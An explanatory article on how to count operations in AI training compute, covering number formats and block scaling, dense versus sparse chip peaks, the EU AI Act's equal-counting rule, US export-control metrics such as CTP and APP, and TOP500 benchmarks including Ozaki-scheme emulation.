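# How to count low-precision and sparse operations when measuring AI compute

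## What an operation is, and how number formats change the count

Developers, researchers and regulators measure the computing that goes into an AI model by counting arithmetic operations. An operation is one multiplication or one addition. An operation on floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures operations per second. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service).

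A bare count treats all operations as interchangeable, which was roughly right for years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, advises readers of its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* to assume 32-bit numbers for most work from before 2019. Since then developers have moved to 16 bits and, in many cases, to 8. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA reported training a 12-billion-parameter model mostly on 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit multiplication takes much less work than a 32-bit one, and a chip built for it can do far more of them in an hour. There is dispute over whether the two should count equally towards the total.

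### Multiply, then add

Most of the work in a neural network consists of weighted sums. The chip multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. This step is called a multiply-accumulate, and by the usual convention it counts as two operations. Hardware often does both in a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, so some profilers (programs that tally operations while other software runs) count it as one. Epoch AI counts two because chip makers generally do so when they state peak speeds. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, also calls two the standard convention. Mixing the conventions causes a factor-of-two error, separate from any error due to number formats.

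Matrix multiplication consists of many of these weighted sums. If one matrix has m rows and k columns and the other has k rows and n columns, the result has m × n entries, and each entry takes k multiply-accumulates. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the total is 2 × m × k × n, the formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices therefore takes two billion operations, while applying a simple function to every entry of one of them takes about a million. The gap widens as the matrices grow, because the operations for multiplication rise with the cube of the side length and those for the simple function rise with the square.

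This is why matrix multiplication makes up nearly all of the arithmetic in training. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the operations and running time of one layer of BERT, an early Google language model, on NVIDIA's V100 chip. Matrix multiplications accounted for 99.80% of the operations. Normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, accounted for 0.17%, and element-by-element work for 0.03%. The multiplications took only 61% of the time, because the other steps spend most of their time moving data. The time shares come from an old chip and old software, but the shares of arithmetic follow from the model's design, whatever chip runs it.

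Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. It needs about twice the operations of the forward pass, because every layer requires two matrix multiplications instead of one, for the gradients of its inputs and of its weights. People therefore usually count only matrix multiplications. Erben and colleagues recommend this for regulatory reporting, citing the BERT breakdown. The cost model in *RPEG* (2026), a system for training reasoning models, also counts only matrix multiplications and treats the remaining steps as limited by memory access.

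### How a format stores a number

A floating-point format divides its bits into three fields. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits hold a power of two, which sets the rough size of the number, and the mantissa bits hold the digits that follow a leading 1. For ordinary values:

value = (−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − bias)

The bias is a fixed offset that lets the exponent field represent negative powers. More exponent bits give a wider range between the smallest and largest values, and more mantissa bits give finer steps within it. For example, 2.7 equals 1.35 × 2, but an 8-bit format with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits cannot represent 1.35 exactly. The nearest available value is 1.375, so 2.7 becomes 2.75, stored as 0 1000 011.

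| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | 2.7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.70000005 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.39 × 10^38 | 2.703125 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2.699219 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 2.75 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 2.5 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently between range and precision. BF16 is the first half of an FP32 number. *Golden Ruler* (Vasilev, 2026), a catalogue of number formats, notes that it keeps all eight exponent bits and has seven mantissa bits. It covers nearly the same range as FP32 in much coarser steps. FP16 has finer steps than BF16, but its largest finite value is 65,504. The 8-bit formats make the same trade, and their names give the split: E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and E5M2 has five and two. Four bits leave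 little room for this trade. *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) lists all sixteen codes of FP4: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign.

Integers have no exponent. INT8 covers the whole numbers from −128 to 127 in even steps, whereas floating-point values are closer together near zero. The steps of E4M3, for example, are 0.25 wide around 2.7 and 32 wide around 400. To store fractions, an integer format needs a separate scale factor, so that 27 with a scale of 0.1 stands for 2.7. An integer multiplication is not a floating-point operation, so a literal count of FLOP would leave it out. For the same reason, NVIDIA lists the INT8 speed of its H100 chip in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) and the FP8 speed in teraFLOPS, although the two figures are identical.

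### Shared scales for small blocks

A format whose largest value is 6 cannot hold the numbers in a real network on its own, so block scaling stores one scale factor for each small group of neighbouring values. *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (2026) gives each value in the MX formats, an open industry standard, as V = X × P, where P is the short number stored for that value and X is a power of two shared by the whole block. *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) sets the block at 32 values and the scale at 8 bits.

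Suppose the largest value in a block is 24. The conversion rule takes the largest power of two that does not exceed it, 16, and divides by the largest power of two in FP4, 4, which gives a shared scale of 4. The value 24 is stored exactly, as 6 × 4. A 9 in the same block is rounded to 2 × 4, or 8. A 0.7 is rounded to zero, since 0.7 divided by the scale is 0.175, which is closer to 0 than to 0.5. One large value can therefore cause small values in its block to round to zero, and smaller blocks limit this loss. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16. It stores the block scale in E4M3, which allows scales between the powers of two, and adds one FP32 scale for the whole array.

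Storing the scales adds bits to each value. *MXCode* (2026) gives the total per value as the element's bits plus the scale's bits divided by the block size. That is 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits for MXFP4 and 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits for NVFP4, excluding NVFP4's single scale for the whole array. The bit length of a "4-bit" number therefore depends slightly on whether the scales are counted. The scales also require some arithmetic, which the formula 2 × m × k × n omits.

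### Why shorter numbers run faster

A chip's wires, registers and memory carry a fixed number of bits per clock cycle, so they can deliver twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. Designers usually include enough multipliers to process the extra numbers. NVIDIA (2022) states that FP8 on the H100 uses half the storage of FP16 or BF16 and has double the throughput. Erben and colleagues treat it as typical for throughput to double when the number of bits is halved.

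Doubling the peak rate each time the number of bits halves is a design habit, and chips depart from it. On the H100, going from 32 to 16 bits raises the peak rate by far more than a factor of two. Ordinary FP32 arithmetic peaks at 67 trillion operations per second and BF16 at about 989 trillion, because BF16 runs on tensor cores, units built solely for multiplying matrices, and ordinary FP32 does not. NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips depart from the pattern differently. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, 6-bit operations run no faster on them than 8-bit ones, and going from 8 bits to 4 doubles the rate on the GB200 but triples it on the GB300.

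Low-precision operations shorten only the inputs, and the running total has to stay in a longer format. When a thousand ones are added up in E4M3, with rounding after every addition, the total stops at 16. The next value the format can hold is 18, so 17 falls halfway, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 16 every time. FP32, with 24 significant bits, can count ones exactly to more than 16 million. The H100's tensor cores therefore take FP8 inputs and accumulate in FP16 or FP32. Blackwell's tensor cores sum the products within a block, multiply that partial sum by the scale factors and add the result to a total that ends up in FP32.

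An "8-bit operation" is thus an 8-bit multiplication followed by an addition that uses more bits, and the name describes only the inputs. Whole training runs also mix formats. In its 4-bit run, NVIDIA kept about 16% of the linear layers (those that multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights) in BF16, and the attention steps, which relate each word to the others, in BF16 or FP32. Applying a rule that treats formats differently therefore requires the share of operations in each format, which a single label for the run does not give.

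### Operations performed, peak rate and achieved rate

Much confusion about AI compute comes from mixing up the number of operations in a training run with two different speeds. The number of operations depends on the model and its data, so the same run takes longer on a slower chip but needs no more operations. The peak rate is a chip's theoretical top speed in a given number format, with every multiplier busy in every cycle. The achieved rate is the speed a particular run reaches on a particular chip.

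Utilisation is the number of useful operations per second that a run achieves, divided by a stated peak. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models. Chips fall short of their peak because data arrives from memory too slowly, chips wait for one another across a network, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. If the V100 in the BERT measurements had multiplied matrices at its full peak for 61% of the time, with the other steps contributing almost no arithmetic, its utilisation would have been only about 61%.

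Utilisation depends on which peak it is measured against. An H100 that achieves 400 trillion operations per second has a utilisation of 40% against its 16-bit peak and 20% against its 8-bit peak. An analyst who estimates a run's total operations by multiplying chip time, peak and an assumed utilisation must therefore use a peak and a utilisation for the same format.

### One chip for one hour

A count based on the H100's peak throughput depends on the number format and on whether the peak assumes sparsity. NVIDIA's data sheet for the SXM version lists 1,979 teraFLOPS for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, each with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing service that runs these chips, explains that the marked figures assume sparsity and that the values are half as large without it. Sparse peaks count the multiplications by zero that the chip skips when two of every four adjacent values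 are zero. The dense peaks, which apply to ordinary matrices, are about 989 teraFLOPS for BF16 and 1,979 for FP8.

Let one H100 run for an hour, or 3,600 seconds, at full peak:

| Peak used | Trillion operations per second | Count for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 3.56 × 10^18 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 7.12 × 10^18 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 1.42 × 10^19 |

Operation counts for the same hour on the same chip can differ fourfold. One factor of two arises because the chip performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit inputs as on 16-bit inputs. The other comes from counting operations that the chip skips because an input is zero. The figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second needs a label because it is both the sparse peak at 16 bits and the dense peak at 8 bits. No real run would reach any of these peaks. At 40% utilisation of the dense peak, an hour of 16-bit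 training comes to about 1.4 × 10^18 operations.

### The rival counting rules

Suppose the chip runs for the hour at its dense 8-bit peak. Equal counting, which counts every operation as one regardless of format, gives 7.12 × 10^18 operations. Counting only operations at 16 bits or above gives zero for the 8-bit multiplications. Bit-length weighting counts each operation in proportion to the bits in its inputs, as US export controls do when rating chips. Expressed in 16-bit operations, it gives 3.56 × 10^18, the same as an hour of 16-bit work. A learning-based discount converts the 8-bit compute into the amount of 16-bit compute that would have produced an equally good model, so the count depends on how well 8-bit training works. If it works as well as 16-bit training, there is no discount and the count is again 7.12 × 10^18.

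Researchers use such counts to compare the training of different models and follow the trend over the years. Lawmakers use them to set thresholds, and the choice of peak directly affects when a threshold is reached. At full speed, it takes about 2.8 million H100-hours to reach 10^25 operations by the dense 16-bit figure, and about 0.7 million by the sparse 8-bit one. Buyers, analysts and export officials use them to compare hardware, often by expressing a mix of chips as a number of H100s. They must decide which format's peak to use when one chip offers 4-bit arithmetic and another does not.

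## Counting every operation as one

Both the European regulator and an association of the companies it regulates support equal counting. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that developers count any numerical operation the same, integer or floating-point, at any precision. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the same rule for the thresholds in the AI Act. Both bodies use the operation count as an early sign of how capable a model is likely to be, not as a measure of electricity, money or chip time. The case for treating all formats alike depends on that use.

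### Model size, data and capability

The Forum's stated reason is that the total number of operations is the primary driver of capabilities. It cites expert consensus and gives no measurements. The reasoning is easier to follow in the usual approximation for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter per token on the forward pass and four on the backward pass.

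Language models improve in a fairly regular way as developers add parameters and data. Lennart Heim's *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats this regularity as the main reason to regulate by compute. The Commission adds that compute combines parameters and data into one number, so a regulator can set one threshold instead of two. The compute formula does not include the number format. If two developers train the same model on the same data, one in BF16 and the other in FP8, equal counting gives both runs the same total. Bit-length weighting would give the FP8 run half the total of the BF16 run.

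This defence works only if the two models turn out about equally good. Erben and colleagues argue that, for the same number of operations, a model trained in FP32 is only marginally better than one trained in FP16. If they are right, crediting the FP32 run with twice the compute would exaggerate a small advantage, and counting operations equally would be more accurate. But their comparison covers only 32-bit and 16-bit training, so it does not establish that 8-bit or 4-bit operations are worth as much. The assumption of equal quality is least secure for one-bit weights, which can hold little more than a sign.

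In one of the Commission's worked examples, training an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The rule gives the same count for any number format, although the training time differs. The table shows the H100 time for three formats, assuming that the run uses one format throughout and reaches 40% of that format's dense peak.

| Format | Dense peak, trillion operations per second | H100-hours | Equal count |
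|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (ordinary arithmetic) | 67 | about 780,000 | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| BF16 | 989 | about 53,000 | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | about 26,000 | 7.5 × 10^22 |

The chip time differs by a factor of 30, but the count stays the same. The count is therefore nearly useless on its own for estimating a bill or power demand. The Forum acknowledges this limitation, noting that the computational workload may differ with precision. The rule is attractive to someone asking how much training the model received because the count stays constant.

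### Simplicity, and no weights to argue over

A developer knows the planned size of the model and dataset before training starts. Heim points out that companies plan large runs carefully because these occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. Developers may know much less about formats, which can vary from layer to layer, as in NVIDIA's 4-bit run. Under a weighting rule, the developer would have to record the share of operations in each format, and an early estimate could be wrong if engineers moved a few troublesome layers to a longer format during training. Equal counting requires no such record. The Commission wants conditions that are simple to check, because many developers have to work out whether the law applies to them.

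Any weight other than one also needs a justification, and different methods give different weights. An FP32 operation counts twice as much as a BF16 operation if weighted by bit length, but about 15 times as much if weighted by the H100's peak rates. A weight based on speed would also depend on which chip the developer used, because the speed advantage of 4-bit over 8-bit operations differs even between NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300. A weight based on bit length is ambiguous too, because it could include or exclude the shared scales of a block format. A developer close to a threshold would have an incentive to argue for the weight that gives the lowest total.

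The Forum's support for the rule is more persuasive because equal counting does not obviously benefit its members. Any discount for low precision would lower the reported totals of companies that train in 8 bits. Equal counting does simplify members' paperwork, so their support is not entirely against their own interests.

### The European rule

The EU applies two thresholds to the count. Crossing the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations triggers the duties for models with systemic risk, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The Commission's guidelines add a lower, indicative criterion for what counts as a general-purpose model, which is more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text.

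Paragraph 125 of the guidelines applies to both. It states that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision", whatever method a developer uses to estimate the total. It gives no reasons. The AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that implements these provisions, used nearly the same wording in the draft it circulated in April 2025, and the rule stayed the same after a month of public consultation.

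The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base enforcement on the guidelines. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to its policy page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Sources give different dates for the current version of the guidelines. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says the text of 18 July 2025 was formally a draft, which the Commission planned to adopt after translating it into all EU languages. The European Commission's download page offers the translations under the July 2025 date. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The Commission may have formally adopted the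 guidelines on the April date, and the July date may be a mistake for 18 July 2025. The summary describes the same criterion of 10^23 operations and mentions no change to how operations are counted.

### When the count comes from hardware

Developers can also estimate compute from the machines they used. The Commission's formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of each chip and U the utilisation. The number format affects this count through H, because a chip has a different peak rate for each format. The format does not appear in 6 × P × D. Erben and colleagues therefore hold that it matters only for counts derived from hardware.

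Another of the Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That peak is the H100's dense rate for 16-bit formats, although the Commission does not name a format in the example. If the developer had trained in FP8 and reached 50% of the 8-bit peak, the same chip-hours would have given 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting every operation as one keeps this doubling, which is correct by that method's own standard because the chips would have performed twice as many operations.

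The consultation draft was clearer than the final text about mixed number formats. It told developers to average the peak rates if they used the same type of chip "with different number formats". The formula in the final version averages only across different types of hardware, in proportion to the number of units of each, although the duty to be accurate still implies averaging across formats. Suppose a developer's H100s spend 60% of their time on 8-bit operations and 40% on 16-bit ones. Their average peak rate is about 1,583 trillion operations per second. If the developer used the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion instead, with the same utilisation, the total would be more than a third too low, outside the 30% error margin that the Commission allows.

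The same difficulty affects outside checks. Heim lists external verification among the advantages of compute thresholds, because a cloud company could confirm a customer's declared total without seeing the model or the data. But chip-hours alone do not show which format was used, so a cloud company that knew only the 370,000 hours could not tell whether the total was 6.5 × 10^23 or 1.3 × 10^24. Equal counting removes the format from the definition of the total, but anyone calculating the total from hardware use still has to find out the format.

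### Contribution as a test for some operations only

A method that counts operations equally can still exclude some of them. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. The Forum excludes these repeated operations, reasoning that they do not make the model more capable, and the Commission excludes them too. One objection is that if an operation's contribution to the model decides whether it counts, it seems that contribution should also decide how much it counts. An 8-bit operation that contributes slightly less would then count for slightly less.

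The best reply is practical. A recomputed result duplicates one already counted, so nobody needs an experiment to know that it adds nothing. Measuring what an 8-bit operation contributes relative to a 16-bit one would require training comparable models in both formats, and the answer could change with model size and training method. This justifies equal counting as a convention as long as the differences stay small, but it is no reason to think that operations in all formats contribute equally.

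Critics of the Forum have concentrated on parts of its advice other than the equal treatment of number formats. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), Casper, Bailey and Schreier object that the Forum excludes recomputation and discarded branches, allows a choice of methods, and counts only end-to-end training.

### Integers and the wording of the law

The Forum's recommendation covers both integer and floating-point operations, and American thresholds generally do too. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, uses the same phrase and the 10^26 figure. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature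 passed it in June 2025 before later amendments, uses the broader term "computational operations" and gives integer and floating-point operations as examples.

The EU threshold is stated only in floating-point operations, which Article 3(67) of the AI Act defines as mathematical operations or assignments involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, this definition covers multiplying two FP4 values but not two INT8 values, even though FP4 has only 15 distinct values and INT8 has 256.

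That reading could greatly lower the count. In the BERT breakdown by Ivanov and colleagues, matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of all operations. If a developer performed every matrix multiplication in INT8 and the rest in floating point, a run of 10^25 operations with similar proportions would have a literal count of about 2 × 10^22, below both the threshold for systemic risk and the Commission's much lower criterion for a general-purpose model.

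In April 2024, before the Act was final, Heim advised the EU to write "operations" instead of "floating-point operations", so that the threshold would cover any type of arithmetic and match the American order. He noted that most training used floating-point numbers but that this could change. The EU kept "floating-point operations" in the final text.

For now the gap has little practical effect. Large developers train in floating-point formats, and switching to integer formats would not speed up training on the H100, where INT8 and FP8 have the same peak rate. The formula 6 × P × D also counts integer operations, because it does not depend on the type of arithmetic. A developer who used it would report the full total unless legal advice led it to subtract most of it. Paragraph 125 refers to "all operations", which favours the full total, although the reference to floating-point precision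 that follows weakens this reading. The Commission can also use other criteria to designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk.

The Act's definition may also cover some integer formats. It describes floating-point numbers as typically represented by an integer of fixed precision, scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base. Integers in a block with a shared power-of-two scale arguably fit that description, and fit it more easily than plain integers with an arbitrary scale factor.

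A developer could still make the literal argument in court, where the guidelines are not binding. The Act lets the Commission amend the thresholds as technology develops, but changing them would not settle which operations count towards them. This gap would become more serious if chip makers offered integer arithmetic that was much faster than floating-point arithmetic of the same bit length. Developers would then have an engineering reason to train in integers, and they could argue that the Act requires them to report almost none of that computation.

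## Counting only high-precision operations

For decades, the people who ranked supercomputers left out low-precision operations, whereas equal counting gives an 8-bit multiplication the same value as a 64-bit one. Supercomputer users ran simulations of physical systems in FP64, a 64-bit format with 53 significant bits, or about 16 decimal digits. In a long simulation, rounding errors carry over from each step to the next. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026) compares FP64 to error-correcting memory, because it is usually precise enough that programmers need not worry about rounding. A machine that was fast only in low-precision formats was of little use to these programmers, so they had no reason to count its low-precision operations.

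### Composite Theoretical Performance

American export controls began with a milder version of this view. From 1991 to 2006, the US government rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, and restricted exports of machines above a limit, which rose from 6,500 in 2001 to 190,000 by 2006.

The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) set out the calculation in three steps. The exporter worked out the rate of each computing element, typically an arithmetic unit, and multiplied it by a factor for word length, the number of bits in the operands. The exporter then added up the elements, counting all but the fastest at a discount. Elements that shared memory, for instance, counted at 0.75 of their rating. The word-length factor was:

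L = 1/3 + bits/96

The table applies it to a processor whose floating-point speed doubles each time the word length halves.

| Word length | Factor L | Speed relative to 64 bits | Rating relative to 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 2/3 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 16 bits | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 bits | 5/12 | 8 | 3.33 |

The factor falls much more slowly than the word length because the constant 1/3 applies at every length. An 8-bit operation kept more than 40% of the value of a 64-bit one, with an eighth of the bits. Exporters had to rate every word length a processor supported and use the highest result, so this processor's rating would come from its shortest format. Integer units gained less because the method divided their addition rate by three. At eight times the speed, 8-bit integer additions would have rated about 1.1.

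### Why the United States changed the measure

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, replaced CTP as its measure of computer performance. It said that short operations had become ubiquitous in cheap processors through multimedia extensions, which handle several short numbers at once, and that counting them overstated the systems' scientific capability "by as much as a factor of two".

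The bureau did not publish the calculation behind that figure. The word-length factor alone would produce it for a processor that ran 16-bit floating-point arithmetic four times as fast as 64-bit. For a processor that only doubled its speed at 32 bits, the overstatement would be a third.

The complaint about CTP went beyond short operations. The government wanted to control vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of 64-bit numbers, and CTP rated ordinary processors too close to them. CTP was also laborious to calculate. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the calculation sometimes required proprietary details of a computer's design, and even then experts struggled to agree on the right value.

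The United States and Japan proposed a replacement in 2005, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates export controls, accepted it unanimously. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is a weighted sum over a computer's processors:

APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + … + Wn × Rn

R is a processor's peak rate of floating-point additions and multiplications on operands of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, as it does in AI. A processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an R of zero, however fast it is in shorter formats. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The bureau based these weights on the share of peak performance that machines reached in real applications, and called the 0.3 a rough approximation. The result is in Weighted TeraFLOPS, and the new control limit was 0.75.

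The guide's examples show how much the weights affected the ratings. An AMD Opteron processor at 2.6 GHz completed two 64-bit operations per cycle, or 0.0052 trillion per second, and was rated 0.00156. A vector processor in NEC's SX-8 completed eight per cycle at 2 GHz and was rated 0.0144. The NEC processor's peak speed was about three times the Opteron's, but its rating was about nine times as high. A computer needed 53 of the NEC processors to exceed the limit, or 481 Opterons joined by a specially designed network. Opteron servers linked by ordinary Ethernet would never have reached the limit, because the rule did not add up performance across such a network.

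APP therefore used precision only to decide whether an operation counted, and its fractional weights depended only on the type of processor. The bureau expected licence applications for these computers to fall by about 90%, which at the time meant six fewer in six months. Some electronics controls continued to use CTP, and the United States later returned to weighting operations by word length when it adopted Total Processing Performance for AI chips.

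### Supercomputer rankings

The TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, also counts only 64-bit work. Each machine solves a large set of linear equations, the Linpack benchmark. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* fixes the number of operations for n equations at:

2/3 × n³, plus smaller terms that grow with n²

Dividing this number by the running time gives the machine's score. Solving ten million equations, for example, takes about 6.7 × 10^20 operations. LineShine, the Chinese system at the top of the November 2026 list, sustains 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second (2.198 exaflop/s), so it would need about five minutes.

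Because the operation count comes from a formula, a machine could raise its score by using a faster method to solve the equations. The rules forbid Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations than usual. They also forbid solving the equations in lower precision and then refining the answer, and emulating floating-point arithmetic in software with integers. TOP500 says these exclusions are needed to keep results comparable across all computers.

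A companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows lower-precision arithmetic. The solver factorises the matrix, the step that takes the most computation, in a short format such as FP16 and gets an approximate solution. It then calculates in 64 bits how far this solution is from satisfying the equations, uses the low-precision factors to compute a correction, and repeats until the answer is as accurate as a 64-bit solver's. The scoring convention is usually described as crediting the machine with the operations of the 64-bit algorithm, about 2/3 × n³, whatever formats it used. A higher score therefore means that the machine reached an equally accurate answer sooner.

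The order of the world's fastest computers depends on whether low-precision operations count. El Capitan, an American system, scored 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP in June 2026, as IT-Online reported, but only 1.809 on the 64-bit benchmark. The higher figure means that it handled the same nominal workload about nine times as fast, not that it performed 16.7 × 10^18 64-bit operations per second. LineShine led the 64-bit ranking that month, but Tom's Hardware placed it fourth in mixed precision. It gains only a factor of 3.6, mainly because it has no low-precision accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). That puts it at about 7.9 exaflop/s, less than half of El Capitan's score.

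In practice, HPL-MxP comes close to equal counting, because the credited total is nearly the number of operations the machine performs. Factorising an n × n matrix takes about 2/3 × n³ operations in any format, and the number each correction adds grows only with n². The credited and performed totals can differ far more when a chip builds 64-bit results out of many shorter multiplications.

### Emulated 64-bit multiplication

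This works like long multiplication. A device that handles only two digits at a time can multiply 1,234 by 5,678 if the numbers are split into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. It computes four short products, then shifts and adds them to get the exact answer, 7,006,652. Leaving out the product that contributes least, 34 × 78, gives 7,004,000, which is wrong by about 0.04%.

The Ozaki scheme, named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, does this with whole matrices. In the version for 8-bit integers, the program:

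1. scales each row of one matrix and each column of the other by its largest value, and splits both into slices that hold a few bits of every number;
2. multiplies pairs of slices on the chip's INT8 units, which add up the products exactly in 32-bit integers;
3. scales the results back and adds them together in FP64.

With s slices per matrix there are s² pairs, but dropping those that affect only the last digits leaves s(s + 1)/2 matrix multiplications. An INT8 number holds seven bits besides its sign, so the 53 significant bits of FP64 need eight slices, or 36 multiplications. *DGEMM on Integer Matrix Multiplication Unit* (Ootomo, Ozaki and Yokota, 2023) reports that an earlier implementation on FP16 units used 10 to 20 slices, which works out to 55 to 210 multiplications. A newer version, Ozaki II, works with remainders after division by several different numbers, and the number of multiplications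 it needs grows in proportion to the number of pieces instead of the square.

The scheme can save time despite the extra work because low-precision operations are so much faster. Ootomo and colleagues multiplied matrices up to about six times as fast as NVIDIA's standard 64-bit routine on consumer graphics chips, which have little 64-bit hardware. They also sped up a quantum circuit simulation by up to 4.33 times at FP64 accuracy. NVIDIA now includes the scheme in cuBLAS, its library for matrix arithmetic.

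Suppose a program multiplies two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices in this way with eight slices. Leaving aside the splitting and scaling, there are three defensible totals:

| Operations counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Those of the 64-bit multiplication it replaces | 2 × 10^12 |
| All 8-bit operations in the 36 slice multiplications | 7.2 × 10^13 |
| Only the 64-bit additions that combine the results | 3.6 × 10^9 |

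Crediting the result, as HPL-MxP does, gives the first total. Counting every operation equally gives the second, which is 36 times as large although the user receives the same matrix. Counting only the 64-bit operations actually performed leaves out almost all of the arithmetic. The few 64-bit additions it includes took about 40–50% of the running time in the original INT8 program, and *Performance Enhancement of the Ozaki Scheme on Integer Matrix Multiplication Unit* (2024) reports cutting this to 10–20%.

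The older rules also don't fully cover emulation. TOP500 specifically excludes emulation with integer arithmetic. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino and Ozaki, 2026) later adapted Ozaki II to FP8 units, because NVIDIA reduced INT8 speed on its Blackwell Ultra and Rubin chips. FP8 is a floating-point format, so the exclusion does not literally cover this method, although TOP500's requirement for double-precision operations presumably rules it out. APP has a similar problem with a chip that has no 64-bit units but can emulate them. Under the bureau's guide, the rating should be independent of software, which suggests a rating of zero even if the chip could produce 64-bit results quickly.

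There are still good reasons not to treat emulated and native operations as identical. Agullo and colleagues note that emulation can cover a narrower range of values and round differently. If the numbers in a matrix vary widely in size, the program needs more slices or loses accuracy. The scheme also has little benefit for calculations that spend most of their time moving data, as much of scientific computing does.

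### From simulation to AI

The bureau wanted to know how well a computer could run scientific and military simulations. In 2006, the low-precision operations in a cheap processor mostly handled pictures and sound, so counting them would have made an office computer look more like a weapons laboratory's machine than it was. Giving these operations a weight of zero was crude but sensible for the bureau's purpose, and it was easy to check.

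Counting only high-precision operations has become less sensible even for simulation. HPL-MxP solvers and the Ozaki scheme both reach 64-bit answers mainly through low-precision operations, so you can no longer tell from the format of the inputs how accurate the result will be. Agullo and colleagues, most of whom work on scientific computing, hope their field will stop quoting plain operations per second and instead measure the time and energy needed for a result that users can trust.

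Excluding low-precision operations doesn't work for AI, because those are the operations that matter most. A count of 64-bit operations would leave out nearly all the work of training a large model. If a simulation and a language model each ran on the same machine for a month, the count would include the simulation but almost none of the language model's work. Applied to AI, the bureau's own reasoning supports the opposite rule, since 64-bit arithmetic adds little to a language model and a chip's 64-bit speed is a poor guide to how fast it can train one.

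The TOP500 shows how much a 64-bit measure now misses. Its November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the organisation's estimate that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, much of it in clusters built for AI. The low turnover partly reflects a shortage of components, which makes it weaker evidence, but that shortage arises from demand for chips used mainly for work the ranking does not count.

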